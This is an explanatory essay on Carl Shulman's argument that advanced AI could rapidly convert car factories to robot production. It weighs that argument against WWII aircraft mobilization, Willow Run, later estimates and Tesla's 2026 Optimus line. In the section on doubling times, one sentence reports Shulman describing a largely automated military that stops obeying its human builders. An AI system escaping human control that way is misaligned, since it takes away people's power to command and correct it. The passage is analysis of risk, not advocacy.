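# Carl Shulman's Wartime Mobilization Argument for Fast AI-Driven Industrial Growth

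## What did Shulman argue, and what is the wartime example for?

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argues that once AI systems can do skilled mental work, existing industry could very quickly switch to making robots, which could then build more factories and robots. His historical example is the United States in the Second World War, when makers of cars and other civilian goods switched to military production.

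Shulman made the argument in June 2023, during about half an hour of a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He had studied philosophy and law, and at the time he advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. He was answering the many people who, he said, can picture AI getting very clever on servers but cannot see how anything outside the servers would change. A year later he went over the same ground with more figures in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can do.

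Shulman describes two feedback loops in both interviews. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up the research that makes better AI systems. In an industrial explosion, robots and factories build more robots and factories, so physical output grows faster and faster. The pace of the industrial loop depends on its doubling time, the time that a stock of robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce an equal quantity of itself. Shulman thinks the pace matters a great deal for politics. He told 80,000 Hours that people would have far less chance to respond if AI went from a small share of economic and scientific activity to nearly all of it in two years instead of twenty.

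The wartime example bears on conversion, a step that comes before the industrial loop gets going. Conversion means switching an existing factory, with its workers and suppliers, from one product to another. It differs from building a new factory and from mobilization, in which a government uses orders, contracts and rationing to redirect a whole economy's labor, materials, factories and equipment to war production. The United States did all three at once, which is partly why the example is hard to interpret.

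### From software to hands

Shulman puts software first because it depends least on making new things. A software improvement runs at once on every chip already in a data center, whereas a better chip design takes months to reach production and does nothing for older chips. In 2023 he estimated that AI software efficiency was doubling about every eight months, and he expected AI researchers to shorten that to four months, then two, then one. Each doubling might need 25 to 35 percent more research effort than the last, but it would also roughly double the AI workforce available for research. By the time these gains ran out, the computers used for a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds.

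The argument's claims about physical industry are all conditional on an intelligence explosion. A reader who doubts that one will happen can still ask how industry would change if it did.

AI would next operate machines that can already be controlled remotely, such as cars and industrial robots. When Patel asked whether existing robots were dexterous enough for much physical work, Shulman replied that there are also few of them. Manufacturers make hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, the better ones cost about $50,000 each, and the whole industry takes in tens of billions of dollars. Hands are the scarcest part. Companies make them in very small runs, partly because nobody has software good enough to control them, and Shulman expects production to grow once that software exists.

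In the meantime, the economy would rely on AI-directed labor, in which human workers provide movement while an AI tells them what to do, for example through a phone or headset. Shulman observes that even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, and only a limited part on manual motion. If hand motions make up about 10 percent of work today, moving people from offices into physical tasks could give a rich country ten times as much manual labor. He also thinks an expert AI coach could multiply the output of low-paid workers by five or ten, given that mean income worldwide is around $10,000 a year and skilled workers in rich countries earn more than $100,000.

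Shulman says that last estimate holds on a naive view, "if you ignore the delay of capital adjustment", meaning the time it takes to make tools for all these newly productive people. An accountant moved to factory work would need machines such as lathes, even with perfect instructions through an earpiece.

### Converting the car industry

The robot industry is tiny compared with the car industry, which by Shulman's figures makes more than 60 million cars and takes in over $2 trillion a year. So he proposes converting car factories to make robots. If car makers produced the same total mass in robots as they now produce in cars, he says, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

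Shulman does not show the steps, but they can be reconstructed by assuming that a car weighs 1,500 kg and a robot 80 kg. Sixty million cars then weigh 90 billion kg, as much as about 1.1 billion robots.

Estimating robot output by mass is generous, though. If the car industry's $2 trillion in revenue had to pay for 1.1 billion robots, each could cost only about $1,800, but a good industrial robot cost $50,000 in 2023. At that price, the same revenue would buy only 40 million. Shulman grants that a kilogram of car is worth "somewhat less" than a kilogram of high-end robot. He also expects AI to remove most of the wage bill, since wages mostly pay for skill and education rather than physical work. That would lower the cost, but not obviously by a factor of nearly thirty. The billion is better read as an estimate of how much material the industry can handle than as a forecast of its first-year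 output.

He then brought up the war in two sentences. He told Patel that the conversion of American industry "took place over several years", "really amazingly ramped up military production" and happened "without the aid of superhuman intelligence and management at every step". He did not discuss any particular plant, give a production figure or say what slowed the conversion. A year later he mentioned wartime mobilization to 80,000 Hours in one line, as one of several examples of very fast expansion, along with the spread of ChatGPT, the multiplication of new maize varieties and the growth of Tesla and Amazon. Later writers produced the plant-by-plant comparisons and conversion timetables that now circulate.

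Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 2024 interview, was unsure about the company examples. A fast-growing firm can hire people whom others have trained and draw on the rest of the economy's existing resources, but an economy that has to reproduce all of its own equipment cannot. Shulman answered that Tesla and Amazon had to build real factories and warehouses, and that the relevant question is how fast each input can double. Wiblin's doubt also applies to the wartime example, because car makers began with buildings, presses and experienced foremen. Wartime conversion is much stronger evidence of how quickly a country can redirect existing factories than of how quickly factories can reproduce themselves, for which Shulman has a separate argument.

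The wartime example applies to the robots' bodies but not to the computers that would run them, because Shulman does not suggest that a plant built for something else could become a chip plant. He recalls that in 2021 the chip designer Nvidia accounted for less than 10 percent of revenue at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, and that much of that was for gaming. He infers that existing chip factories could raise their output of AI chips more than tenfold by making fewer chips of other kinds. Further growth would require new chip factories, which he admits can take a long time to build, although very high prices might prompt extraordinary efforts to build them faster.

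### How fast robots could build robots

Shulman imagines the converted industry growing to ten times the size of today's car industry, or about a third of the present economy, and making 10 billion humanoid robots a year. Human physical labor would then hardly matter, and growth would depend on the doubling time.

Shulman estimates the doubling time from how long equipment takes to earn back its price. An H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, cost about $30,000. If it does work that a skilled person would be paid $100 an hour to do, it earns back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous running. Robots would take longer. A $50,000 robot that works around the clock at the level of the best factory workers might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, and so earn back its price in a few months.

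Patel remarked that these were financial returns. Shulman agreed, and said that the physical returns would diverge from them. A robot looks like a bargain while human labor is expensive, but a few billion robots would make that kind of labor cheap. In the end, the important quantity is the machine time and material needed to make the next machine.

Faster growth raises the capital cost of each robot. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and makes 100,000 robots a year. Its owner would normally pay it off over about ten years, or a million robots, which adds $1,000 to the cost of each. If the whole system is to double in one year, the factory has to pay for itself in that year, which adds $10,000 to the cost of each robot.

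Shulman expects savings of about the same size to offset the added cost. He thinks cheap mental labor, much larger production and better designs could cut costs tenfold or more, bringing a $50,000 robot down to perhaps $5,000 at today's slower pace of investment. Even if the entire $5,000 were capital cost, paying it off in one year would only raise the cost back to $50,000, and the robot would do work now worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. He concludes that AI-directed workers, existing robot makers and converted car plants would need less than a year to produce robots that outperform human arms and legs. The stock of robots would then double in less than a year, and later in months.

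The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the tenfold saving, which is a judgment. Shulman supports it mostly with related cases. For chips, he told 80,000 Hours that TSMC had revenue of around $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover all of that $100 billion from a single year's sales, TSMC would have to more than double its prices, which buyers could afford if a chip pays for itself in two weeks. Solar panels in very good locations return the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. The payback takes longer if manufacturers have to build panel factories very quickly, but the price of panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he thinks energy supply could double in a month with further progress of that kind. Some cyanobacteria double in a day or less under ideal conditions, so nothing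 in physics forbids such rates.

Shulman said in 2024 that if anything holds back fast industrial growth, it will be physical machines. He gave the example of machine tools, the powered lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal parts. His proposed test was whether a set of machine tools needs more than a year to make its own mass in new ones. He thought the numbers for physical machines looked good, but he gave no figure for machine tools in that exchange.

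Whether industry grows over years or months matters a great deal. An industrial base that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of the 2023 interview, Shulman describes humans building a largely automated military within months, which then stops obeying them.

### The four premises

The wartime example is an inference from a harder case to an easier one. American managers in the 1940s converted much of an industrial economy in several years with ordinary human talent. An economy with advanced AI would also start from a large stock of civilian factories, and it would have far better thinking at every stage, so it ought to convert at least as fast. The inference is a reasonable one provided that the later case really is easier, or at least no harder in some other respect that matters more. Shulman does not set out what this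 requires. It comes to four premises:

1. The wartime speed came from conversion. If most of the weapons came out of new plants that the government paid for, or from workers and machines that had stood idle during the Depression, then the war tells us less about what existing car factories can do.

2. Cars are as close to robots as they were to aircraft. Shulman compares cars and robots by mass and by value per kilogram. Neither figure settles whether the presses, tools and suppliers that make car doors and gearboxes can make the small motors and precise gears of a robot's hand.

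3. The slow part of conversion was thinking and coordination, which AI can supply. Redesigning a product for mass production, planning a new assembly line and training workers all fit this description. Waiting for a machine tool or a shipment of steel does not, except so far as better planning would have shortened the wait.

4. Orders, incentives and materials would be comparable. In wartime the government bought nearly everything the converted plants made, and it kept scarce metals away from civilian uses. Shulman relies on profit to do the same work, on the view that companies hold back from rapid expansion mainly because they fear that demand will not last. A car maker would have to believe in the demand for robots strongly enough to stop making cars, and the copper, magnets and electric power would have to come from somewhere.

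## How fast did American industry convert, and what slowed it?

American factories delivered 6,028 military aircraft in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944. Output never rose tenfold within a calendar year, though by weight it rose about twelvefold in two years. Car companies contributed a great deal, especially by making engines, but did much of that work in new plants that the government paid for. That weakens Shulman's first premise, that the wartime speed came from conversion.

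### From the first orders to the peak

Britain and France started the expansion of American aircraft production. Their orders in 1939 and 1940 brought its peak forward by as much as a year, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. In May 1940, as Germany overran France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year, when the industry could make at most about 15,000.

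American industry converted very little for most of that summer. Seven weeks after Congress voted the money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. Congress had lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 percent of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that a short emergency would leave them owning empty factories, so they asked to deduct the cost of new factories from taxable income over five years instead of sixteen to twenty. Congress gave way on both the profit limit and the tax deduction in October.

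Car makers had even less reason to hurry, because they were in their most prosperous period since 1929. In May 1941 the government ordered a 20 percent cut in car production for the model year starting that August, and it later negotiated a deeper one. Because officials measured the cut against the previous twelve months, the companies stockpiled steel and raised car output to new highs before it took effect.

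When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the combat aircraft plants authorized since June 1940 had delivered a plane. The economic historian Alexander Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that only one in twelve of the more than 300,000 wartime aircraft had been built by then. The government halted production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942. By June the car industry had finished most of its conversion, and about 66 percent of its machine tools were being used for war work. Field dates the peak of economic mobilization to November 1943. In 1944 roughly 40 percent of manufacturing went into munitions.

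*Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official Army Air Forces tables, lists the number and weight of military aircraft that factories delivered each year. The growth factors below are calculated from those totals. An airframe is an aircraft without its engines and equipment.

| Year | Aircraft | Growth on previous year | Airframe weight (million lb) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
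| 1940 | 6,028 | | 23.1 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | ×3.2 | 81.4 | ×3.5 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | ×2.5 | 275.8 | ×3.4 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | ×1.8 | 654.2 | ×2.4 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | ×1.1 | 961.1 | ×1.5 |

American aircraft output rose 7.9-fold by number and 11.9-fold by weight from 1940 to 1942. Weight is the better measure because small trainers fell from 45 percent of aircraft in 1940 to 8 percent in 1944. The 1940 base was very small, and from 1941 to 1943 output by weight rose eightfold. Individual products could grow faster when they began near zero; heavy bomber production, for example, rose from 318 in 1941 to 2,615 in 1942.

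Production slowed in 1944 because the government cut its aircraft programs, not because industry had reached a physical limit. The official history concludes that the country could have made more munitions than it did. The earlier totals somewhat overstate how many planes were ready to fight. *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the same history, describes a network of modification centers that added guns, armor and radios to planes after they left the factory. Manufacturers also neglected spare parts to keep up deliveries of whole aircraft. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts.

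### New plants and old ones

Much of the wartime capacity was new. By Field's estimates, government-owned plant added about 8 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1941, 27 percent in 1942, 41 percent in 1943 and 50 percent in 1944. The government provided 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Floor space for making airframes, engines and propellers grew from 13 million square feet at the start of 1940 to 175 million at the end of 1943.

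Car companies assembled more than half of the aircraft engines, but often outside their car plants. Packard made Rolls-Royce engines in a Detroit factory that had stood unused. Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new engine plants. Chrysler's Dodge division ran one in Chicago that cost $173 million and had as much floor space as the entire American aircraft engine industry at the start of 1941.

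Converted plants probably made less than half of the car makers' aircraft engines, since most of the engines the country made during the war came from new plants. The exact share of the car makers' total war output that came from converted plants is uncertain, because *The Army Air Forces in World War II* does not divide that output between old plants and new. By early 1941, officials had concluded that no car company would convert its own factories while its competitors kept making cars, and they saw no alternative to paying for new factories.

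Conversion did not always save time. A new engine plant took about 23 months to build and bring into full operation. Converting a car engine factory to aircraft engines took about as long, because making the special machinery took as long as putting up a new building. This is evidence against expecting a large head start from an existing factory and its workforce.

Engines were an unusual case, and conversion was usually quicker than new construction. An aircraft assembly plant took 31 months on average to reach full operation, including 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane. A plant that already made aircraft still took 28 months to reach full production of a different type, although it usually kept making the old type for part of that time.

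Switching from one car model to another could also reduce production. Hugh Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, recalls Ford's change from the Model T to the Model A in 1927, which required a complete retooling. Ford made about 1.55 million cars in 1926 and 400,000 in 1927.

### The dispute over idle car plants

The share of a car plant that a company could reuse depended largely on its lathes, presses and other machine tools. A general-purpose lathe can turn a shaft for a car or an aircraft, but a machine designed to bore one engine block may be useless for any other. A press needs new dies, the shaped blocks that form the metal, for each new part.

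In December 1940 Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers proposed using the car industry's idle capacity to build 500 fighters a day without cutting car production. He argued that half the industry's capacity was unused and that engine plants would convert readily. Under his plan, companies would pool their machine tools under a board that included union representatives. Car makers replied that only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions, while labor leaders and the machine-tool industry said 50 percent. Car makers also did not want to share control with a union, and aircraft makers feared new competitors. The government had dropped the plan by the end of January 1941.

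The 66 percent figure from June 1942 shows that the car makers had been far too pessimistic. It does not fully prove Reuther right, because it covers every kind of war work and the industry had by then stopped making cars. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* doubts that such a large program could have run alongside normal car production. It also considers fighters the wrong choice, because the forces were short of bombers and combat soon made 1940 designs obsolete. The target of 500 fighters a day was also extravagant, since over 300 working days it comes to 150,000, nearly four times as many as the country built in 1944.

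Army trucks were much easier for the car industry to make. The industry's munitions output rose from $142 million in 1940 to $933 million in 1941, before conversion began in earnest. Motor vehicles and parts, which required little or no change to the plants, made up more than 70 percent of the 1940 output and 56 percent of the 1941 output. Aircraft engines were harder, though they had more in common with car engines than airframes had with car bodies. Only Ford and one division of General Motors later assembled whole aircraft on a large scale.

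### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way Detroit built cars. Because the government financed a new factory, Willow Run is a test of whether a car company's managers and methods could transfer to aircraft, but it provides little evidence about converting a car plant.

Ford's Willow Run plant built the B-24, a four-engine bomber that another company, Consolidated, had designed. According to the *Chronology* in a University of Chicago Press book on Willow Run, the Army Air Corps issued letters of intent to Ford on 21 February 1941, Ford broke ground on 18 April, and the first bomber came out on 10 September 1942, almost 17 months after groundbreaking.

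Only 24 followed that route by the end of the year. In February 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into the defense program, said there was "virtually no production" at Willow Run (Evening Post, *Plane Production at New U.S. Plants*, 1943). The plant delivered 1,291 bombers that year and 3,991 in 1944.

Ford's Willow Run plant reached its famous rate of one bomber every 63 minutes, counting only working hours, in March 1944, 35 months after groundbreaking. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from The Henry Ford museum in Dearborn, reports 453 planes in 468 hours, or about 15 per calendar day, with two nine-hour shifts six days a week. The museum dates this to April, and the official history gives a lower peak of 428 planes, in August. All these accounts put the plant's best month about three years after construction began.

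Willow Run produced its first plane about as quickly as the average assembly plant but took a few months longer than average to reach full output. *The Production Record* nevertheless places Ford behind most other airframe manufacturers in getting into production, though many of them had been expanding plants that already made aircraft.

Some of the delay came from the amount of tooling required. According to an article from the Ann Arbor District Library, 900 people worked day and night to design the tooling, and the bomber needed more than 30,000 dies, the number needed for eight or nine car model changes. Better planning might have shortened the design work, but toolmakers would still have had to cut the dies.

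Changes to the bomber made this worse. The Air Corps issued eight between September 1940 and December 1941, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*, and more followed after the plant opened. Ford's methods relied on a fixed design, so each change required expensive work on the assembly line. Planners could have avoided part of this disruption, since the Army Air Forces later learned to keep production models fairly stable and make many changes in the modification centers. But planners in 1941 could not have known everything that combat would reveal about the aircraft.

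Officials and Ford failed to plan for housing because they assumed that workers would commute to the rural site. The federal government announced a permanent community of 6,000 homes in May 1942, cut it to 2,500 in August and switched to temporary housing in October. Meanwhile, workers camped near the plant in conditions so unsanitary that the state police evicted them. The first dormitories opened in February 1943, five months after the first bomber, and the first family apartments followed that August.

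Poor housing must have made it harder for Ford to keep its workers, but the draft also took many. Edsel Ford, the company's president, told senators that more than 10,000 employees had left since the summer of 1942, about half of them for the armed forces, according to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943).

Ford also tried to do too much on one site, Willow Run. In April 1943 it agreed to move some of the work to other manufacturers. Employment at the plant then fell from 42,506 in June 1943 to 28,411 a year later, while annual output tripled. The improvement took time, and in September 1943 Army officers were so worried about late deliveries that they suggested the government take over the plant's management.

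### Shortages of tools, metal and managers

Other aircraft makers had similar troubles, and the worst shortage changed as the war went on. Until the end of 1942 it was often machine tools. A bomber plant in Omaha had only half its machine tools on 1 January 1942, the date it was due to be fully equipped. Aluminum then became the main worry until the summer of 1943. It was already short in March 1942, when a War Department official told the White House that Ford could double its daily output of large aircraft engines if the company could get enough of the metal. Later in the war, companies worried more about skilled labor.

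Managers and engineers were scarce for most of this time. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. *The Production Record* cites a study that ranks the time needed to build up management among the "principal factors limiting the speed of the wartime expansion". This is good evidence for Shulman's premise that thinking and coordination were the slow part.

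Officials at the time disagreed about how much shortages were to blame for late aircraft. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, mainly blamed poor management, and other officials accused manufacturers of hoarding aluminum and ordering it badly. The Army Air Forces insisted that materials were short. Better coordination could have moved aluminum from companies that hoarded it to companies that lacked it, but it could not have helped as much with machine tools, because the industry that made them was small, specialized and hard to expand.

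Producers improved quickly with practice. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the labor needed to build a B-17 bomber fell from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later. Field finds that overall manufacturing productivity still fell during the war.

### How the government directed the effort

Most weapons had only one buyer. The economist Kazuhiro Mishina notes that the B-17 was virtually Boeing's only product while it was in production, and that the government was the only customer.

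The government also carried most of the financial risk. It usually built plants through a federal body, the Defense Plant Corporation, and leased them to companies. When a company borrowed to build its own plant, the government could guarantee to pay the full cost within five years. Many supply contracts reimbursed a producer's costs and added a fixed fee, so a company could take on an unfamiliar product without risking ruin. Rockoff concludes that the country converted through hard work and "spending lots of money", and he does not consider it a miracle.

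From the second quarter of 1943, officials used the Controlled Materials Plan to allocate steel, copper and aluminum among producers, and deliveries became smoother. They had already cut car production in 1941, mainly to save scarce materials. In 1939 the car industry had used 18 percent of the country's steel, half its rubber, and about 14 percent of its copper.

Car makers' conduct before Pearl Harbor is evidence against Shulman's premise that profit could replace government orders. The government was offering large contracts and paying for plants, but the companies kept their own factories on cars, which were selling well, and none wanted to lose customers to a rival. They converted those factories on a large scale only after the government stopped all of them from making cars. However, the government taxed excess profits, which reduced the gain from switching, and a company that expected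 robots to earn far more than cars would have a stronger motive to switch than Chrysler had in 1941.

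## Could car and chip factories switch to robots and AI hardware as quickly?

Tesla replaced a car line with a robot line in 2026, and the change took months. The company kept the building and moved workers over but installed new machinery. By August it was making several hundred humanoid robots a week, roughly 2 percent of its planned rate. Writers who have built on Shulman's argument expect converted factories to make far more, and the best-known estimate is a billion robots a year within five years.

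### A billion robots a year

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, starts from the 90 million cars the world makes each year, which weigh 135 billion kg in total at 1,500 kg each. He assumes that converted car factories could produce half that mass in robots weighing 80 kg each. That gives 844 million robots a year, which he rounds to a billion and thinks possible "perhaps in under 5 years". Shulman also estimated a billion, but he assumed that fewer cars are made and that converted factories would produce as much mass as before.

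The 50 percent figure is a guess, and Todd asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible the idea is. The exact figure matters less than whether conversion works at all. If robot makers started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled output annually, they would need 17 years to reach a billion. Todd guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make the build-up two to ten times faster than past ones.

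Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Todd with a guess based on wartime aircraft production. He thought robot output might grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years, if people alone ran the effort with wartime urgency. He guessed the same increase would take about one year with superintelligence in charge and governments waiving regulations.

Aircraft makers never sustained such a pace. Their output by weight grew 42-fold from 1940 to 1944, and the growth rate fell every year. If robot makers started at 10,000 robots a year and matched that growth, they would be making about 420,000 a year after four years. Todd also noted that growing tenfold every year for five years would exceed what the wartime economy achieved.

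*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, has AI surpassing humans at every task during 2027 and factories making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The timeline is bolder than the quantity, which is small compared with Todd's. By his method, 12 million robots a year would take the capacity that now makes about 1.3 million cars, less than 2 percent of the world total. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

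Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander defended the scenario in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 interview with Patel. Alexander said the wartime conversion to bombers took about three years and called it "a comedy of errors". He guessed that AI could do it three times faster. Patel doubted that bombers were a good comparison for robots.

Alexander's figure of three years matches the time Willow Run took, but Ford built that plant from scratch rather than converting an existing one. Alexander also described builders putting up a giant plant and its workers' housing at the same time, after which "everything went very quickly". At Willow Run, the housing came late and production fell badly behind. Better planning would have saved some of the time, but there is no evidence in the record that it would have made the work three times faster. Alexander gave the scenario as a whole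 only about a 20 percent chance of matching the real pace of events.

### Robots by the kilogram

Prices support Patel's doubt better than weights do. By Shulman's figures, a car sells for about $22 per kilogram. Todd estimates that a humanoid robot costs about $100,000, or $1,250 per kilogram for an 80 kg robot, which is about 56 times as much.

Todd expects large-scale production to close most of the gap. He assumes costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 16.6 doublings, which would cut the cost per robot to about $2,500, or $31 per kilogram. A billion robots would then cost $2.5 trillion, not much more than the car industry's yearly revenue.

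Todd reaches $2,000 slightly differently. Ten doublings bring the cost to about $10,000, and he thinks another tenfold fall is plausible because a robot contains much less material than a car. He then doubles the result in case the parts for fine movement remain hard to make. A $2,000 robot that ran around the clock for three years would cost 8 cents an hour, before maintenance and electricity. He thinks demand at such prices could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

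At a 20 percent learning rate, the estimates by weight and by price roughly agree. Small changes in the rate make them diverge, and Todd cites rates from 5 to 40 percent in other industries. At 10 percent, a robot would still cost about $17,000, and a billion of them would cost $17 trillion. At 30 percent, a robot would cost $270, probably less than its materials would cost.

Using a single rate also means assuming that all the parts get cheaper together. Batteries, cameras and processors already come from very large industries, so robots would add few doublings to the total output of those parts. The prices of precision gears, joint motors, touch sensors and hands could fall further, but a billion robots a year would need two billion hands, and nobody has made anything like them in such numbers.

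Suppliers would have to grow along with the factories. A reader commenting on Todd's essay objected that the factory is seldom the bottleneck. Car plants depend on surrounding companies that make seats, pumps and motors, and a shortage of one part can stop the line. The reader added that complex machines with many precise joints, such as surgical robots, are still made in something closer to a workshop, and predicted, without giving evidence, that the build-up would take 20 years. The point about suppliers is strong, though, and Todd acknowledges that a single component, such as a particular sensor, might hold everything up.

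### How long robots would take to double

Manufacturers could convert the car plants only once. After that, growth would depend on the doubling time. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, gives two rough estimates of that time, both assuming today's machines run by cheap, plentiful AI.

Forethought first compares the value of a factory's buildings and machines with the value the factory adds in a year. A factory worth $1 billion that added $1 billion a year could, in principle, produce its own equivalent in one year. For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought cites Bureau of Economic Analysis figures of $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, which give a doubling time of about two years.

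Those two figures must be in trillions, because American GDP was about $26 trillion in 2022 and manufacturing accounted for roughly a tenth of it. The error does not affect the ratio. Forethought's summary table also shows the fraction upside down, but the calculation uses it the right way up.

Forethought argues that superhuman management could cut the two years by a factor of two to four, and estimates a year or less. It concedes that wages make up about half the cost of producing new capital, but thinks running factories day and night would more than compensate.

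The two-year starting point is itself optimistic, because the ratio covers only manufacturing. New factories also need power stations, mines and railways, which take much longer to produce output worth as much as they cost. Much of what manufacturers make is food, medicine and fuel, and the plants that make these could not easily switch to making machines.

The second estimate resembles Shulman's payback calculation. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, at twice the average worker's productivity, would produce $240,000 of value a year and repay its $100,000 cost in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because new factories cost more than rented space and take longer than a few weeks to build. It then shortens the estimate to about a year by assuming that half of a robot's cost is human mental work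 that AI would do for almost nothing. The calculation relies on today's wages, as Shulman's does.

Forethought gives two estimates of the initial doubling time, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" in the supporting appendix. Over a decade, a stock that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every three years grows about tenfold. Past experience better supports the longer estimate. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high, and that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

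Forethought also expects AI-directed human labor to bring a one-time gain before robots take over. It multiplies a twofold gain from better-instructed workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs, and rounds the result to ten. The threefold gain is based on the gap between top and average firms, but some of that gap probably reflects better equipment, which AI advice through a headset would not supply.

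### Chips

Converted car plants could not make the computers that robots need, because their equipment is built to press, weld and paint metal. Chip making requires nearly dust-free rooms and lithography machines, which project patterns onto silicon to print circuits with features measured in billionths of a meter. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of these machines, and it delivers a few dozen a year. A car company could offer a chip maker a site, a power connection and some builders, but almost none of the equipment.

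New chip plants take years to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. As Shulman argued in 2024, buyers could pay for very rapid expansion, but how fast ASML can build and test more lithography machines doesn't depend only on money.

Shulman expected chip makers to increase their output of AI chips tenfold by making fewer chips of other kinds, but much of that increase has already happened. High-performance computing, the category in which TSMC counts AI chips, supplied about half of its revenue in 2024, so switching the rest of its production to AI chips would increase output by much less than tenfold.

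On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (Tesla, 2026), its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that without a large chip plant of its own, the company "simply won't have enough AI chips" to expand robot production. Musk was arguing for a very expensive project, but the company is acting on the same view. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it was buying equipment for a chip plant in Austin that was "still in its early stages". It had not yet announced a site for the larger plant.

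### Tesla's robot line

Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X, and the last ones left the Fremont factory in early May. Tesla took 46 days to dismantle the old lines, according to Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a company video. The new equipment included a production line from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for batteries, actuators (the units that move a robot's joints) and other parts, as the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *马斯克发布大合照* (2026). Tesla announced on 21 October that it had started producing its Optimus robot there.

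That was less than six months after the last car. In the 1940s, converting a car engine factory to aircraft engines took about 23 months, but that figure includes the time to reach full production, which Tesla is far from reaching. According to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, Musk told investors in October that reaching the planned million robots a year would take "a year, maybe longer". Even on that schedule, the whole change would take at least 17 months. Tesla had also almost certainly ordered much of the machinery before it stopped making the cars.

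Tesla gave up very little car production to make room for robots. In the year to March 2026, all its models other than the Model 3 and Model Y made up 3 percent of the vehicles it produced, and that figure includes the Cybertruck as well as the two discontinued cars. Tesla kept making its best-selling cars, much as Detroit did in 1941. This is weak evidence that a car company would give up its main business for robots, though one might do so if the robots worked well.

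Tesla does not publish its robot output. The best figures come from The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, as summarized in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert 2026). Tesla made a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, on the way to 20,000. A tenfold rise in a few months is faster than anything in the wartime aircraft figures, but it started from a very small base.

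Few of these robots do useful work. Tesla keeps most of them for testing, training and collecting data, and those in its factories perform specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. The company plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks to train its AI. It expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The model now in production is not the one it intends to sell.

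The hand is the hardest part to make. The Information reported that hands were fragile, that parts arrived on the line out of alignment and that suppliers could not maintain quality at higher volumes. Musk said in October that fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear, because a robot's skin does not heal. Tesla's engineers also still had doubts about the reliability of the custom gears.

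This complicates Shulman's expectation that companies would make many more robot hands once they had software good enough to control them. Tesla has the money, the factory and a strong motive, yet it still cannot make hands that last. But it also lacks the AI that Shulman's argument assumes, and Musk lists the robot's AI among the unsolved problems. Far better AI might well design a tougher hand, but engineers would still have to run that hand for a long time to find out whether it wears out.

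Musk's account of suppliers is the clearest evidence against assuming that making robots is much like making cars. He said that when Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windshields from existing companies, but for Optimus "there is no supply chain". Tesla has had to find new suppliers or make the parts itself. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that the scarcest of them limits how fast it can be produced. Musk has an interest in lowering expectations for a slow start, but The Information also found problems with suppliers.

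To increase output, Tesla is constructing a new building in Texas for a second robot line. It eventually aims to make 10 million robots a year there, ten times the planned capacity of the converted space in Fremont.

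## What do economists object, and what are the replies?

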